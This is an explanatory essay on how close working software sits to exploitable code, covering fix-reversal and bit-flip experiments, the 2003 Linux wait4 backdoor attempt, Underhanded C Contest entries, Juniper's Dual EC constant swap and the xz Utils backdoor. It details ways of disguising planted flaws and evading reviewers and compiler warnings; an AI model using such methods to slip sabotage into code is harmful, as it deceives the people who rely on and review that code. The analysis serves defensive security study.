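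The experiment works less well when automated. Git, the usual tool for recording changes, failed to apply the old fixes in reverse on the latest version of every project. *ARVO* (2026), a larger collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, has the same problem, so it searches the project's history for a version where many of the reversed fixes still apply, and keeps only the bugs that crash the program as intended.

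*EvilCoder* (2020) offers better evidence on exploitability, though for only one flaw. It looks for paths by which outside input can reach a sensitive operation, then changes the code along a path to create a vulnerability. Given the patched version of a program with a known exploitable CVE, it recreated the vulnerability automatically. In four open-source projects, it found 22 to 158 pairs of an entry point and a sensitive operation, and each pair usually offered dozens of places to insert a flaw. Nobody had shown these candidates to be exploitable, but they suggest that a program can have many slightly altered versions worth testing for exploitability.

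### Disabling thousands of checks

Undoing a real fix changes code where somebody has already found a flaw. To learn how common it is for code to be a small edit away from a flaw, we would want to make the same kind of edit where no flaw has been found before. *FixReverter* (Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) did roughly this.

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) studied 814 CVEs for ten minutes each and identified 170 whose fixes followed one of three patterns. In the most common, with 155 cases, the developer added a check that stops or skips some work if a value is unusable. The other two patterns add a condition to an existing statement, or correct a value if it is out of range. The paper notes that the three patterns cover only 20.9 per cent of the CVEs, so they represent a minority of the ways a program can go wrong. Still, in that fifth of cases, the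 fixed program was roughly one condition away from the vulnerable one.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote a tool that finds code with the same form as those fixes and undoes it, whether or not it was a fix. For the most common pattern, the tool usually replaces the whole condition with 0, which C treats as false, so the check never triggers. Before making a change, the tool analyses whether a bad value could get past the disabled check and reach an operation that uses it to access memory. The researchers ran the tool on ten programs, then ran five fuzzers on the modified programs three times each, for 24 hours per run.

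| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches for the three patterns | 28,005 |
| Left after the analysis of where values could go | 8,012 |
| Injected, after dropping those that failed on a simple starting input | 7,910 |
| Reached by at least one fuzzer | 1,927 |
| Triggered, with an input that the missing check would have caught | 638 |
| Enough to crash the program alone | 219 |

Only 2.8 per cent of the injected bugs crashed a program by themselves. In 638 cases, a fuzzer supplied an input that the original check would have caught, but in about two thirds of these the bug still did not cause a crash by itself. The program may have taken a path that never used the bad value, or a later check may have caught it.

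The 2.8 per cent figure could be too high or too low as a measure of density. More fuzzing would probably have found more crashes, as Zhang and colleagues expect. They inserted all of a program's bugs at once, so one that crashed the program early could have hidden others, which is one of the criticisms in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers*. The preliminary analysis also discarded some places that would have worked. When the researchers ignored its results in one experiment, a fuzzer found 14 crashing bugs that the analysis had ruled out and 102 that it had allowed.

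Other features of the experiment raise the figure. The tool changed only code that looked like a safety check, and the analysis had already removed 71 per cent of the candidates. Changing arbitrary lines would probably have produced a lower figure. The researchers also compiled the programs with detectors that turn silent memory errors into crashes. That is sensible for testing fuzzers, but a crash does not show that a bug can be exploited, and nobody tried to exploit the 219.

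The experiment also found 221 combinations of two or three bugs that crashed a program when no smaller set within them did so on the same input. Some flaws therefore appear only after several changes, each of which looks harmless when tested alone. Thousands of bugs can form an enormous number of pairs and triples, so the count of 221 gives very little indication of how common such combinations are.

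### Flipping bits in login programs

A compiled program has one one-bit change for every bit in its file, so we can at least count the possible changes. A researcher can make some of them and see what happens.

In *An experimental study of security vulnerabilities caused by errors*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2001) changed single bits in two kinds of internet server, an FTP server (which transfers files) and an SSH server (like OpenSSH). They changed the part of each program that decides who may log in, and concentrated on errors that affect which instruction runs next. They then counted the outcomes of the "activated" cases, where the program reached the altered instruction.

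Between 1 and 2 per cent of activated errors compromised security for as long as the altered program kept running. Another 43 to 62 per cent crashed the program, and 7 to 12 per cent made it misbehave without signalling a failure. The remaining quarter to half presumably had no visible effect. About 8.5 per cent of the crashes also opened a temporary window of vulnerability. That works out to another 4 to 5 per cent of activated errors, so the commonly quoted 1 to 2 per cent leaves out most security failures.

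These rates apply only to the login code, which made up 2 to 8 per cent of the programs' instructions. If errors elsewhere were all harmless and equally likely to be activated, the rate for a whole program would be between 0.02 and 0.16 per cent. Some errors elsewhere are exploitable, such as the off-by-one error in OpenSSH's code for channels, and counting them would raise the rate. But a random error is likely to fall in code that goes unused for a long time, and counting such errors, which Xu and colleagues' percentages exclude, would lower it. The calculation therefore gives only a rough sense of how quickly the rate can fall when errors are not confined to the most sensitive code.

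Xu and colleagues attribute many of the security failures to the way x86 encodes its instructions, and they proposed a different encoding. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017) lists what the one-byte code for "jump if equal" can become when one of its eight bits flips. Four of the eight results are jumps with other conditions, including "jump if not equal", which reverses the decision. The other four stop the processor, save a value, combine two values, or change how the processor reads the bytes that follow.

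Gruss and colleagues looked for such bits in sudo, a program that lets authorised users of Linux and similar systems run commands as root after giving a password. They chose ranges of the compiled program by hand, automatically tried every one-bit change within those ranges, and sorted the altered programs by how they behaved. They then examined the results by hand and found 29 places where changing one bit broke the password check. All 29 were in the instruction that tests the result of the check or in the jump that follows it.

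The 29 flaws are better evidence of how close sudo is to being exploitable than of how common such flaws are in it. Each one shows that the working program was one bit away from letting in somebody with the wrong password. Dividing 29 by the number of bits in sudo would not give the density of flaws, because the researchers searched where they expected to succeed and left out some promising code. They had identified a second region, which decides whether a user may use sudo at all, but counted only the flaws in the password check. The true number for the whole program is probably higher than 29.

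The share can be much higher in a single piece of data. *Mayhem* (Adiletta, Tol and colleagues, 2023) describes a 32-bit variable in sudo where changing any single bit made a wrong password pass, because the program accepted any value except zero. Sudo's developers have since redesigned the check. As in Dullien's experiment, the altered bits were in a running program's data, so the result does not measure the distance between two programs.

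### Changing one token of source code

Changing bits at random imitates a programmer's mistakes poorly, because many bit changes have no counterpart in source code and one changed character in the source can alter many bits in the compiled file. Mutation testing imitates them better. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "<=" in place of "<", and the developers check whether their tests fail.

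To measure density this way, one would make every one-token mutant of a safe program and count the exploitable ones. The mutants are easy to make, but it is hard to tell which are exploitable because an ordinary test suite only shows that a program's behaviour has changed.

*Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) avoids this problem by using vulnerabilities that researchers have already demonstrated. Its 45 cases come from Vul4J, a collection of real flaws in Java programs, each with its fix and at least one test that the vulnerable version fails. Researchers can use those tests to check whether a mutant of the fixed program behaves like the vulnerable one. The study left out some flaws because a few tests still failed after the fix.

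This design measures something narrower than density. A mutant might introduce a new vulnerability, but the tests would miss it because they check only for the old one. At the same time, the study starts from code where a serious flaw is known to have been possible, and such code may be more fragile than average. A mutant that fails the same test also may not be exploitable in the same way. The resulting rate would measure how often small changes recreate known flaws, and we could not apply it to all the code in a program.

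Some researchers insert a pattern associated with vulnerabilities and assume the code is then vulnerable, without demonstrating it. Qi and colleagues warn that such changes do not always produce valid vulnerabilities. Counting them all would overestimate density, perhaps by a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for example, disabled checks outnumbered bugs that crashed a program on their own by 36 to 1.

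### Chance and choice

A working program often seems to be only one small edit away from being exploitable, or a few lines away if we count lines instead of edits. The share of small edits that make a program exploitable is low in the experiments that come closest to measuring it, although none of them measures it for a whole program. A low share protects a program much better against accidental changes than against someone who can choose the edit.

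If 1 per cent of the possible changes to some piece of code would make it exploitable, someone making changes at random would need about 69 independent changes to have an even chance of introducing a vulnerability. People would also notice many of the harmful changes. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, an error was at least 20 times as likely to crash the server as to compromise it permanently, and people notice when a server crashes.

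A success rate of 1 per cent is not low for someone who can test a change before using it. They would need about 100 attempts on average, which a computer can make unattended. At 0.02 per cent, they would need about 5,000. Gruss and colleagues tested the bits in sudo automatically, although they chose where to look and examined the results by hand. Someone who understands the code may not need to search by trial, because they can read it to find the password check and choose the edit that disables it.

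The search requires a way to recognise success. This is simple for a password check, because the searcher can enter a wrong password and see whether the program accepts it. With a memory error, the searcher may see only a crash, and would then have to work out whether any input could turn it into control of the machine. Recognising the right change could therefore be much harder than finding it for such flaws.

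## Flaws planted on purpose: the 2003 Linux attempt and the Underhanded C Contest

Someone who plants a flaw can choose where to put it and which input or circumstance triggers it, so they can pick a trigger that honest users and testers will almost never produce. They can also disguise the flaw as a mistake in case anyone finds it.

A flaw planted on purpose can be as small as an accidental one. OpenSSH's missing "=" would have looked the same if a developer had left it out deliberately. Because nobody can tell from such a line whether the flaw was intentional, there is little public evidence on planted flaws. It comes from a few incidents that somebody noticed and from contests in which programmers plant flaws for a prize.

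### Two lines in the Linux kernel

In 2003, the Linux kernel's developers kept their main source in BitKeeper, a version control system from Larry McVoy's company, BitMover. Some people preferred an older system, CVS, so BitMover automatically converted the source and put a CVS copy on a public server. On 5 November, McVoy told the kernel mailing list that somebody had altered a file in that copy directly (McVoy, 2003, *BK2CVS problem*).

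The file contained the code for wait4, a call that a program makes to wait for another program it has started. The intruder had added two lines that appear to make wait4 return an "invalid argument" error if the caller passes a certain pair of options and is root. Root is user number 0, so a real check would have used "==" to compare the caller's number with 0. The new code used "=", which set the caller's number to 0 and so gave root access to any program that passed the two options.

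The rest of the added code made this hard to notice. C evaluates the second half of an "and" condition only if the first half is true, so calls with other options did not trigger the assignment. Brian McGroarty, who joined the discussion on the list, believed that the two options normally excluded each other, which would give legitimate programs little reason to combine them. Storing 0 also makes the condition false, so wait4 never set the error in the second line.

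The gcc compiler can warn about an "=" inside a condition, but an extra pair of parentheses marks the assignment as intentional and suppresses the warning. Tomas Szepe noticed that the new line had these parentheses. They would not have looked strange, because many programmers put parentheses around each half of a two-part condition.

The intruder in the 2003 Linux attempt had to add two lines to the kernel, though people usually remember it as a one-character attack. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) calls it "an easily missed, one-character difference", but that is the difference between the planted line and a harmless check that the kernel did not contain.

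They also forged a history for the file. Three entries appeared within 22 minutes on 4 November under the name of David Miller, a trusted developer, who denied making them. The first added the two lines. The second removed 58 lines, and the third put 58 back with an apology for working on the wrong file. Genuine entries ended with a pointer to the matching change in BitKeeper, but these three had none. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* describes the missing item as a pointer to a record of approval.

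### What caught it

A script flagged the file before anyone had read the new lines. Every night, BitMover compared checksums, which are short numbers calculated from a file's contents, for the public copy and its own. This comparison flags a one-character change as readily as a large one, so the addition's small size and disguise didn't help the intruder. McVoy had the file corrected within 24 hours.

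The human review is more ambiguous evidence. McVoy posted the two lines to the list without noticing the "=". Ten minutes later, Zwane Mwaikambo replied, "That looks odd", and after another fifteen, Chad Kitching had worked out that they looked like a backdoor. "Good eyes, I missed that," McVoy answered. So a group of experts took 25 minutes to understand two lines they already knew were unauthorised. A reviewer who met the same lines in the middle of a large patch, with no reason for suspicion, would have found the flaw harder to spot.

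Miller and Barr, in *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt*, presented the incident as proof that "many eyes" make bugs easy to find, but McVoy credited the script in an email they printed. They also reported that the flaw would have let a remote user take control of a machine. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* says it could have helped local users, which seems right because the attacker had to run a program that called wait4.

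The developers disagreed somewhat about how close the lines had come to a release. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said they could not have reached one. He received changes either by email, where he would expect an explanation for any patch to a core file, or through BitKeeper, and he said BitKeeper users would not have taken code from the CVS copy. Theodore Ts'o agreed about official releases but thought a distribution might have built its kernel from the CVS copy. McVoy worried that a CVS user could have unknowingly submitted the lines as part of their own patch. A commenter on *An attempt to backdoor the kernel* (2003) replied that this would not happen to developers who used CVS correctly, because its comparison command leaves out other people's changes.

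It was partly luck that the intruder picked a copy. Torvalds told Miller and Barr that a similar change could be very hard to detect in a project that used CVS for its main source tree, since "two lines of code out of five million" do not stand out. For Linux itself, Ts'o warned that someone might forge a trusted developer's name and email Torvalds a small harmful patch presented as a bugfix. He wanted digital signatures on every change. Signatures would expose a forger, but not a trusted developer who turns out to be hostile, as later happened with xz Utils. Nobody has publicly identified the 2003 intruder.

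### A contest for innocent-looking code

Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005. According to *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015), he took the idea from Daniel Horn's Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, in which programmers wrote vote counters that miscounted. Craver's contest ran every year until 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Its stated purpose was to show how an adversary might sneak something into a program, in the hope of making software development more secure.

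Each contest set a simple task and a way for the program to act against its user. Under the scoring rules in Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009), a program earned more points if it was short and easy to read, and if it misbehaved on any type of computer. It also earned more if it did not look suspicious in a text editor that shows comments, numbers and keywords in different colours. Extra points always went to a program whose bad behaviour, once found, could pass for a beginner's mistake.

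The table describes four of the best entries.

| Entry | Task | Total length | The part that does the harm | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Meacham, 2008 winner | Black out parts of an image | 55 lines | One output statement | An image format that stores numbers as text |
| RHays, 2009 runner-up | Look up luggage records | 71 lines | One wrong comparison and a loop that runs a step too far | C's end-of-text marker, which looks much like the digit 0 |
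| Karen Pease, 2014 winner | Log the posts of users under surveillance | Not given | Two macros, a clock check and a 16-byte buffer, in combination | Macros, which can repeat what the programmer wrote once |
| Linus Åkesson, 2015 winner | Compare a warhead's radiation with a reference | 66 lines in three files | One missing line | C's willingness to join files that disagree about a type |

Meacham's program was supposed to remove a rectangle from an image so that nobody could recover its contents. The image format he chose writes the brightness of each point as a decimal number. *This year's challenge* (Underhanded C Contest, 2008) explains that the program went through the file one character at a time and replaced each digit in the rectangle with a zero. A dark point with a value of 7 became 0, and a bright one with a value of 255 became 000. Both display as black, but anyone who opens the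 file as text can still count the digits. In a scanned document with dark letters on light paper, the digit counts are probably enough to make the words readable.

RHays's program searched an airline's luggage records, and it had to lose a bag if a check-in clerk typed the right comment. Its helper function for comparing text also accepted missing text. The function should have checked for the zero byte that ends text in C, written `\0`, but it checked for the digit `0` instead. The search loop also ran one step too far, so it compared the clerk's comment with a search term that did not exist. Together, these errors hid any record whose comment began with the digit 0, such as one that started "0ffered passenger compensation".

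The two errors also masked each other. If the helper had been correct, the extra step in the loop would have hidden every record with a comment, and the first test would have revealed the problem. The code included three checks of the helper, but they all passed because they used only empty and missing text.

Pease's entry took much more construction. The program was supposed to record the posts of users under surveillance on a service like Twitter without altering their accounts, but Pease designed it to secretly let those users find out. As Craver (2015) explains in *2014 Winners*, the program uses a standard leap-year test that looks like a function but is a macro, text that the compiler pastes in wherever the macro's name appears. This macro uses the year up to three times. Pease replaced the year with a second macro that writes the year to an audit buffer and returns it, so what looks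 like one write can become three.

All three writes happen only if the year passes through every part of the leap-year test, and Pease's second macro ensures that it does. Before each write, the macro checks the computer's clock using a standard function that keeps its result in one shared place, and this replaces today's date with one whose year is 0. The buffer has room for four values, so the two extra values push later writes past its end and over the pointer that records where to write next. The program then sets the creation time in the user's own account to zero, which tells a user who sees it that someone is watching.

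The 2015 contest, sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had the more serious subject of verifying nuclear warheads. The program was supposed to help an inspector confirm that an object was a real warhead by comparing its gamma-ray spectrum, the amount of radiation it gives off at each energy, with a reference. Its hidden purpose was to let the inspected country pass off a fake. Åkesson split his program into three files, one of them a header of definitions for the others to share. The header defines the spectrum's numbers as eight bytes long. One file does not include the header and instead uses a definition from C's own library, which usually makes the same numbers four bytes long.

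That file therefore reads each number as two. It reaches the expected count after reading only the left half of the spectrum, so a cheat can put anything in the right half. Åkesson showed that the misreading also removes most of the information about each peak's height, leaving little more than the peaks' positions. He tested 1,000 fakes, each containing 10 per cent of the reference material. Many failed, but a cheating country would need only one good match.

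### One expression or a whole arrangement

The harmful part of Meacham's program is about one statement long. Printing a single zero for each number would have fixed the leak, and a programmer might have innocently chosen his method because it is so short. RHays needed two errors that worked together. No single line in Pease's program causes the harm. Åkesson left out one line, but he also designed the calculations before the comparison to keep the second half of each eight-byte number empty. Without that, the misread numbers would have been much less predictable.

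Sam Blackburn won in 2009 with a 99-line program in which he left out one comma. The program replaced swear words in the clerk's comment with milder versions from a list. C joins two pieces of quoted text if there is no comma between them, so the four-character replacement for "damn" became nine characters long. The longer text could overflow the comment and mark the luggage record as deleted. This worked because Blackburn had placed the deletion marker directly after the comment and chosen the comment's length so that no spare bytes came between them.

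A fair objection is that the contestants began with an empty file. They could choose the order of the variables, the size of the buffers and the method of calculation to suit the flaw, while somebody who edits an existing program has to take it as it is. The 2013 winner, Alex Olson, shows how much this freedom can matter. One of his files used "int" where another used "long", which are two sizes of whole number. To make use of this mismatch, he also had to put three values in the right order in memory and store distances as negative numbers. The Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge* (2013) describes the negative distances as the only conspicuous part of his entry.

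But a contestant also has very little code to hide a flaw in. Olson's whole program was 54 lines long, and the judge remarked that just solving the problem in that space was hard. Someone editing a large program cannot arrange the code around a flaw, but they can search millions of lines for a place where the existing code already suits one. Zhang and colleagues' tool, for example, found thousands of checks to disable in existing programs without rearranging the code. The Linux intruder needed two lines and left the surrounding code unchanged. The contest is good evidence of how innocent a short new program can look, but the 2003 attempt and the experiments with reversed fixes are better evidence of how large an edit to existing code has to be.

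People also write about only a select few of the entries. The 2008 contest received more than 100, and many of the others were easier to see through. In 2014, Sébastien Paumier left the "!" out of "!=", which tests whether two values differ. The remaining "=" stored a value, as in the Linux lines. Craver listed the mistake among the "outright typos", which he described as predictable but detectable.

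### Triggers and excuses

A planted flaw needs a trigger that its author can produce and that other people rarely produce by accident. Under the contest's 2013 rules, a bug was rare enough if it happened by chance at most 1 per cent of the time. Accidental flaws such as the one in nf_tables can also have rare triggers, but the programmers did not choose those triggers.

Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, distinguishes flaws triggered by a particular input from those that depend on the computer's environment, such as its clock or the owner of a log file. He tended to prefer the first kind because the attacker needs no other access. About a third of the 40 or so entries used the same trick, in which an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, gets past the final comparison. Most of these did not make the shortlist. Some assumed that the attacker could tamper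 with the input, some divided without first checking for zero, an omission experienced C programmers tend to notice, and others relied on contrived conditions.

The flaw in Josh Lospinoso's entry in the same contest was one missing letter, which turned a test for infinity into a call to the sine function. The program then accepted data that it should have rejected. The missing letter was easy to overlook, but an attacker might have been unable to exploit it, because the trigger was a spectrum so extreme that no real object was likely to produce it.

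Deniability depends on how often honest people make the same mistake. Suppose that one developer in 10,000 is hostile and certain to plant a particular flaw, while one honest developer in 100 makes the same error by accident. Among 10,000 developers, we would expect one planted copy and about 100 accidental ones, so anyone who finds a copy should think it is probably an accident. If only one honest developer in a million made the error, the same reasoning would make a planted copy about 100 times more likely than an accidental one. (These numbers are invented, and the real base rates are mostly unknown.)

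A planted flaw is hard to make both useful and deniable. Typing "=" for "==" is a common slip, but not in a check that has no purpose, behind a pair of options that hardly anyone combines, where it makes the caller root. When Mwaikambo wrote that the Linux lines looked odd, Andries Brouwer replied, "Not if you hope to get root." Each mistake in Pease's program is believable on its own, but someone who traced the whole sequence would doubt that they had combined by chance. The wrong character in RHays's helper is easier to excuse. A damaging location alone does not prove intent, though, because accidental flaws sometimes land in very damaging places, as OpenSSH's did.

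### What simple checks caught

The contest's judges knew that every program contained a planted flaw, so the contest did not measure how often reviewers miss them. Even so, Craver stared for some time at one short entry in 2014 without finding its flaw. David Wheeler's study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the American government, comes closer to measuring this, although it tests tools and coding rules more than reviewers.

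Wheeler asked Craver's contest for its full set of entries but had not received it when he wrote, so he used the entries from Horn's earlier contest. These gave him 40 vote-counting programs in C or C++, two of them his own. He found some of the flaws hard to locate even with the organiser's explanations. For four entries, the published explanation was wrong or misleading, or the code it described was missing. One of those four contained no attack, and he left it out of the 40.

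He sorted the flaws and found that 25 of the 40 fell into five groups. Nine misused macros, seven relied on characters that look alike, such as the letter "l" and the digit "1", and five read or wrote outside a buffer. Two hid working code in a comment, and two confused "=" with "==". He then chose five countermeasures:

- a tool that detects memory errors while the program runs
- strict limits on macros
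- a ban on names made from letters that look like digits
- syntax colouring, with a rule that no code may follow a comment on the same line
- a large set of compiler warnings

At least one of these methods caught 30 of the 40 programs. A 31st escaped only because the compiler's check for misleading indentation had a bug. Wheeler judged that six of the other nine would have looked suspicious to a human reader, which left three that were neither suspicious nor detectable by these methods. One of the three depended on a single wrong character, checking twice for a lower-case "n" instead of once for "n" and once for "N".

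The figure of 75 per cent is encouraging but probably overstates how well the countermeasures work. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose them after studying the flaws they had to catch, but argues that he only meant to show that simple checks can work. He ran the compiler on every program but inferred what the memory tool would have found. The contestants were also trying to fool a human judge in 2004, and had no reason to avoid these particular checks. The Linux intruder apparently did think about the compiler, since the extra parentheses silence the warning that Wheeler used to catch "=" in place of "==".

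Still, his results suggest that attackers must trade deniability against the risk of detection. Many of the programs contained the kinds of mistakes that honest programmers often make, which makes the flaws deniable, but toolmakers also have the most reason to write warnings for common mistakes. A rarer mistake may escape the tools, but it is harder to pass off as an accident.

### A changed constant

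Wheeler's countermeasures deal with ways to misuse a programming language. He noted that many winners of a similar contest for cryptography had exploited weaknesses in the cryptography, and he concluded that only specialists could review such code properly. An incident at Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, shows why. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The unauthorised code included a new value for one constant.

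*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, examines the change. ScreenOS made its encryption keys with a random number generator called Dual EC, which relies on two constants, P and Q. Anyone who knows the secret number that connects them can work out the generator's internal state from a sample of its output and predict what comes next. Finding that number from P and Q is practically impossible, but someone who chooses Q can pick the number first and calculate Q from it. In 2012, someone replaced Juniper's Q with their own. If they knew the number behind it, they could record a customer's encrypted traffic and read it.

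The change replaced one random-looking number, a few dozen bytes long, with another. The program's logic stayed the same, so there was no wrong operator or missing check for a reviewer to spot.

As in several contest entries, the small change worked only because of the code around it. Juniper had meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from an attacker. Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran, because another function had already set a shared loop counter to its final value. That error dated from 2008, when Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, and nobody has shown whether it was deliberate.

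Distance from safe to exploitable code is an awkward measure here, because ScreenOS was already exploitable before the intruder's edit. With the second generator out of action, anyone who knew the number behind Juniper's own Q could have exploited it, though perhaps nobody knew that number. The edit may mainly have changed who could exploit the program. Juniper's first repair restored the old Q, and customers couldn't check whether anyone knew the number behind it.

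## The xz Utils backdoor: what was small and what was large

Juniper's intruder needed to change only a few dozen bytes because ScreenOS already contained the cryptography the attack relied on. The person or team who put a backdoor into xz Utils in 2024 had to supply most of the code for their attack themselves. xz Utils is a set of free file-compression tools that most Linux distributions install by default.

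The xz backdoor included a payload, which is the attacker's own code, ready to run. The flaws in OpenSSH, nf_tables and Firefox were mistakes in existing code, and an attacker who found one still had to write an exploit. Comparing the size of a one-character flaw with the size of the whole xz attack is therefore misleading, because the exploit for that flaw can also be long but never appears in the program's source.

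### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin maintained xz, which he called "an unpaid hobby project". Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins on 29 October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. More patches followed. From April 2022, two other correspondents, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained to Collin about slow progress and pressed him to hand over control. Their email addresses never appeared elsewhere on the internet, so both people were probably invented to put pressure on him. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly.

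Most of that code was genuine. After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits and published his notes on the project's website, Tukaani. He marked most of them "OK", but found some ordinary mistakes, such as a copying error and a bug number with a missing digit. In one large change, a loop required 20 bytes of remaining input when it should have required 21, and Collin corrected this off-by-one error before the code went in. Nothing in his notes suggests that the error was deliberate.

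*Closing the Chain* (2025) counts 35 attack techniques in the whole operation and sorts the events into four stages. The first stage, becoming a maintainer, took more than a year.

Jia Tan added the hidden payload to the project on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. Version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor, followed on 9 March.

### Half a second at login

Andres Freund, a developer who described himself as "not a security researcher", noticed that SSH logins on Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time and saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory bugs. On 29 March, he posted his findings to a public mailing list as *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). A refused login took 0.299 seconds before the update to liblzma, xz's compression library, and 0.807 seconds after it. Red Hat assigned the backdoor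 the number CVE-2024-3094. By then, the bad releases were in several distributions' test versions but few finished ones.

OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified SSH server loads a systemd library, which at the time also loaded liblzma, so xz's code was loaded into a program that controls who can log in.

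When such a server starts, it fills in a table with the locations of the functions it uses from libraries, then makes the table read-only. The payload ran before the table became read-only. It searched the server's memory for the entry for RSA_public_decrypt, a function used in checking a login key, and changed that entry to point to its own code. Ordinary logins still worked, but an attacker without an account could now run any command on the machine by attempting to log in with the attacker's own key.

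The search through memory took most of the extra half second. Freund called it "the quite slow step that made me look into the issue".

### An inventory

The project's repository, where developers keep the source and its history, contained malicious files disguised as test data. The release tarballs, the archives that distributions download and build, contained those files and a maliciously altered build script.

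| Part | Size | Where it was | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered build script | 29 lines added, 2 removed | Release tarballs only | Triggered the backdoor during the build |
| Two disguised test files | 33,707 bytes of hidden data extracted from one of them in 5.6.1 | Repository and tarballs | Carried the main script and the payload |
| Main script | 8,236 bytes in 5.6.0 and 9,571 in 5.6.1 | Inside the test files | Added the payload to liblzma |
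| Compiled payload | About 88 kB once unpacked | Inside the test files | Redirected the SSH server's key check |
| Stray full stop | 1 character | A build file, in 5.6.1 only | Left out a sandbox from the xz command |

The line counts come from the comparison in Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024). Of the 29 added lines, 19 are code and ten are comments or blank. Rein Fernhout (2024) extracted the main script from both releases and posted the two versions to the mailing list. He was replying to Jonathan Schleifer, who had measured the payload at 88 kB, thought that was "a lot for just a backdoor in SSH", and wondered whether it did something else as well.

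The test files were a good hiding place because a compression library needs damaged files for its tests. A note in the directory, written long before Jia Tan arrived, said that many of the files were made by hand and that there was no better source code than the files themselves. A reviewer could not read them the way they would read a program. Freund pointed out that no test in 5.6.0 used the two files, but according to Collin's notes on Tukaani, the test script automatically tries whatever files are in the directory.

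*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) argues that the attackers used test files because changing the C code directly "would be obvious". This is convincing for 88 kB of new code that tampers with another program's memory. It would not apply to a single wrong operator, since the mistakes in nf_tables and Firefox were accepted even though they were in plain view.

Tukaani's *xz backdoor* page says that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight commits. The developers left the history alone because the files are harmless without the altered build script, which was never in the repository. The last step from a harmless program to a backdoored one was 29 lines only because the earlier commits had already put the payload in place. Measured from a version of xz without those commits, the attack also includes the main script and the 88 kB payload.

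A reviewer who read every commit would never have seen the altered build script. Comparing the tarball with the repository would have shown the extra file, but release tarballs for projects like xz normally contain many generated build files that the repository lacks. In the 2003 Linux attempt, the nightly comparison worked because the two copies were supposed to match. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) distinguishes attacks that infect a release package from attacks that arrive through a dependency (a library that another program relies on), and puts xz in the second group, though it seems to belong in both.

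### The full stop

Jia Tan's smallest change had no known connection with SSH. The xz command can sandbox itself with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up powers it does not need, so that an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. Before building the command, the build system compiles a very short C program to check whether the computer supports Landlock. If the program fails to compile, the build continues without the sandbox.

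In February 2024, Jia Tan replaced this check with a more thorough one, which was a reasonable change. But the new test program had a full stop alone on a line. This is invalid in C, so the test failed on every computer and the sandbox was always left out. Loganaden Velvindron (2024) traced the line to Jia Tan with a tool that lists who last changed each line of a file.

*CMake: Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check* (2024), which Collin committed the day after Freund's report, changes one line by deleting the full stop. Collin wrote that the old check "never enabled" the sandbox.

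The character was easy to overlook. In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, a comment on LWN, AlecTavi (2024) described reading the change on a phone and missing the full stop. When AlecTavi then copied out the C code to check it for typos, it compiled, because the full stop had disappeared along with the plus signs that mark added lines. Cox thinks Collin, who is listed as the committer, probably missed the full stop too.

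However, the full stop did little harm. It affected only builds made with CMake, one of the two build systems that xz supports, and a contributor signing as sjw (2024) knew of no distribution that used CMake for xz. (The original change and Collin's repair are both to the CMake file, although Cox's timeline places the typo in the other build system's script.) The same contributor noted that version 5.4.6 had no Landlock support, so anyone upgrading from it to the faulty build lost no protection.

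A missing sandbox also doesn't give an attacker access on its own. It only makes a separate flaw in the xz command more useful, and nobody has shown that Jia Tan had such a flaw ready. The full stop is therefore a weak example of a one-character vulnerability.

It is a better example of deniability. A misplaced full stop looks like a typo, and if someone had found it in early March, Jia Tan could have apologised and deleted it. People found it while searching the project's history for anything else suspicious, after the payload had discredited the account. Collin's word "sabotaged" is fair because the same author had hidden a backdoor that month, but the full stop alone would not have been enough to justify it.

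### Why the attacker needed so much

The off-by-one error in OpenSSH took only one wrong comparison because OpenSSH was already handling requests from the attacker. The code in liblzma compresses data, so the attackers could not change who may log in by reversing one of its operators. A wrong character there might have given an attacker control of a program that opened a malicious compressed file, but the SSH server had no reason to open one during a login. To reach the login check from liblzma, the attackers had to add code that found the server's function and replaced it.

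They also wanted to be the only people who could use the backdoor. Systems of this kind use a pair of keys. The program holds a public key, which can be used to check that a message was made with the matching private key but not to make one. After Freund's report, anybody could download and study the payload, but they could not use it to enter an affected server without the private key.

An attacker who plants an ordinary flaw has no such control over who can exploit it. Once an exploit for the nf_tables mistake was public, anybody with an account on an unpatched machine could try it. Whoever plants a flaw like that must expect criminals, rival governments and security researchers to find it and either exploit it or fix it.

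The lock affects how much risk the surviving copies of the backdoor pose. According to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*, researchers at the security firm Binarly found in August 2025 that several old Debian images on Docker Hub, a public library of software packages, still contained the backdoor. Debian's developers declined to remove the images and described them as historical artefacts. If the lock works as intended, only the holder of the private key could use the backdoor in those images. The decision would be harder to defend if the images contained an ordinary vulnerability that anyone could use to gain root access by following a well-documented exploit.

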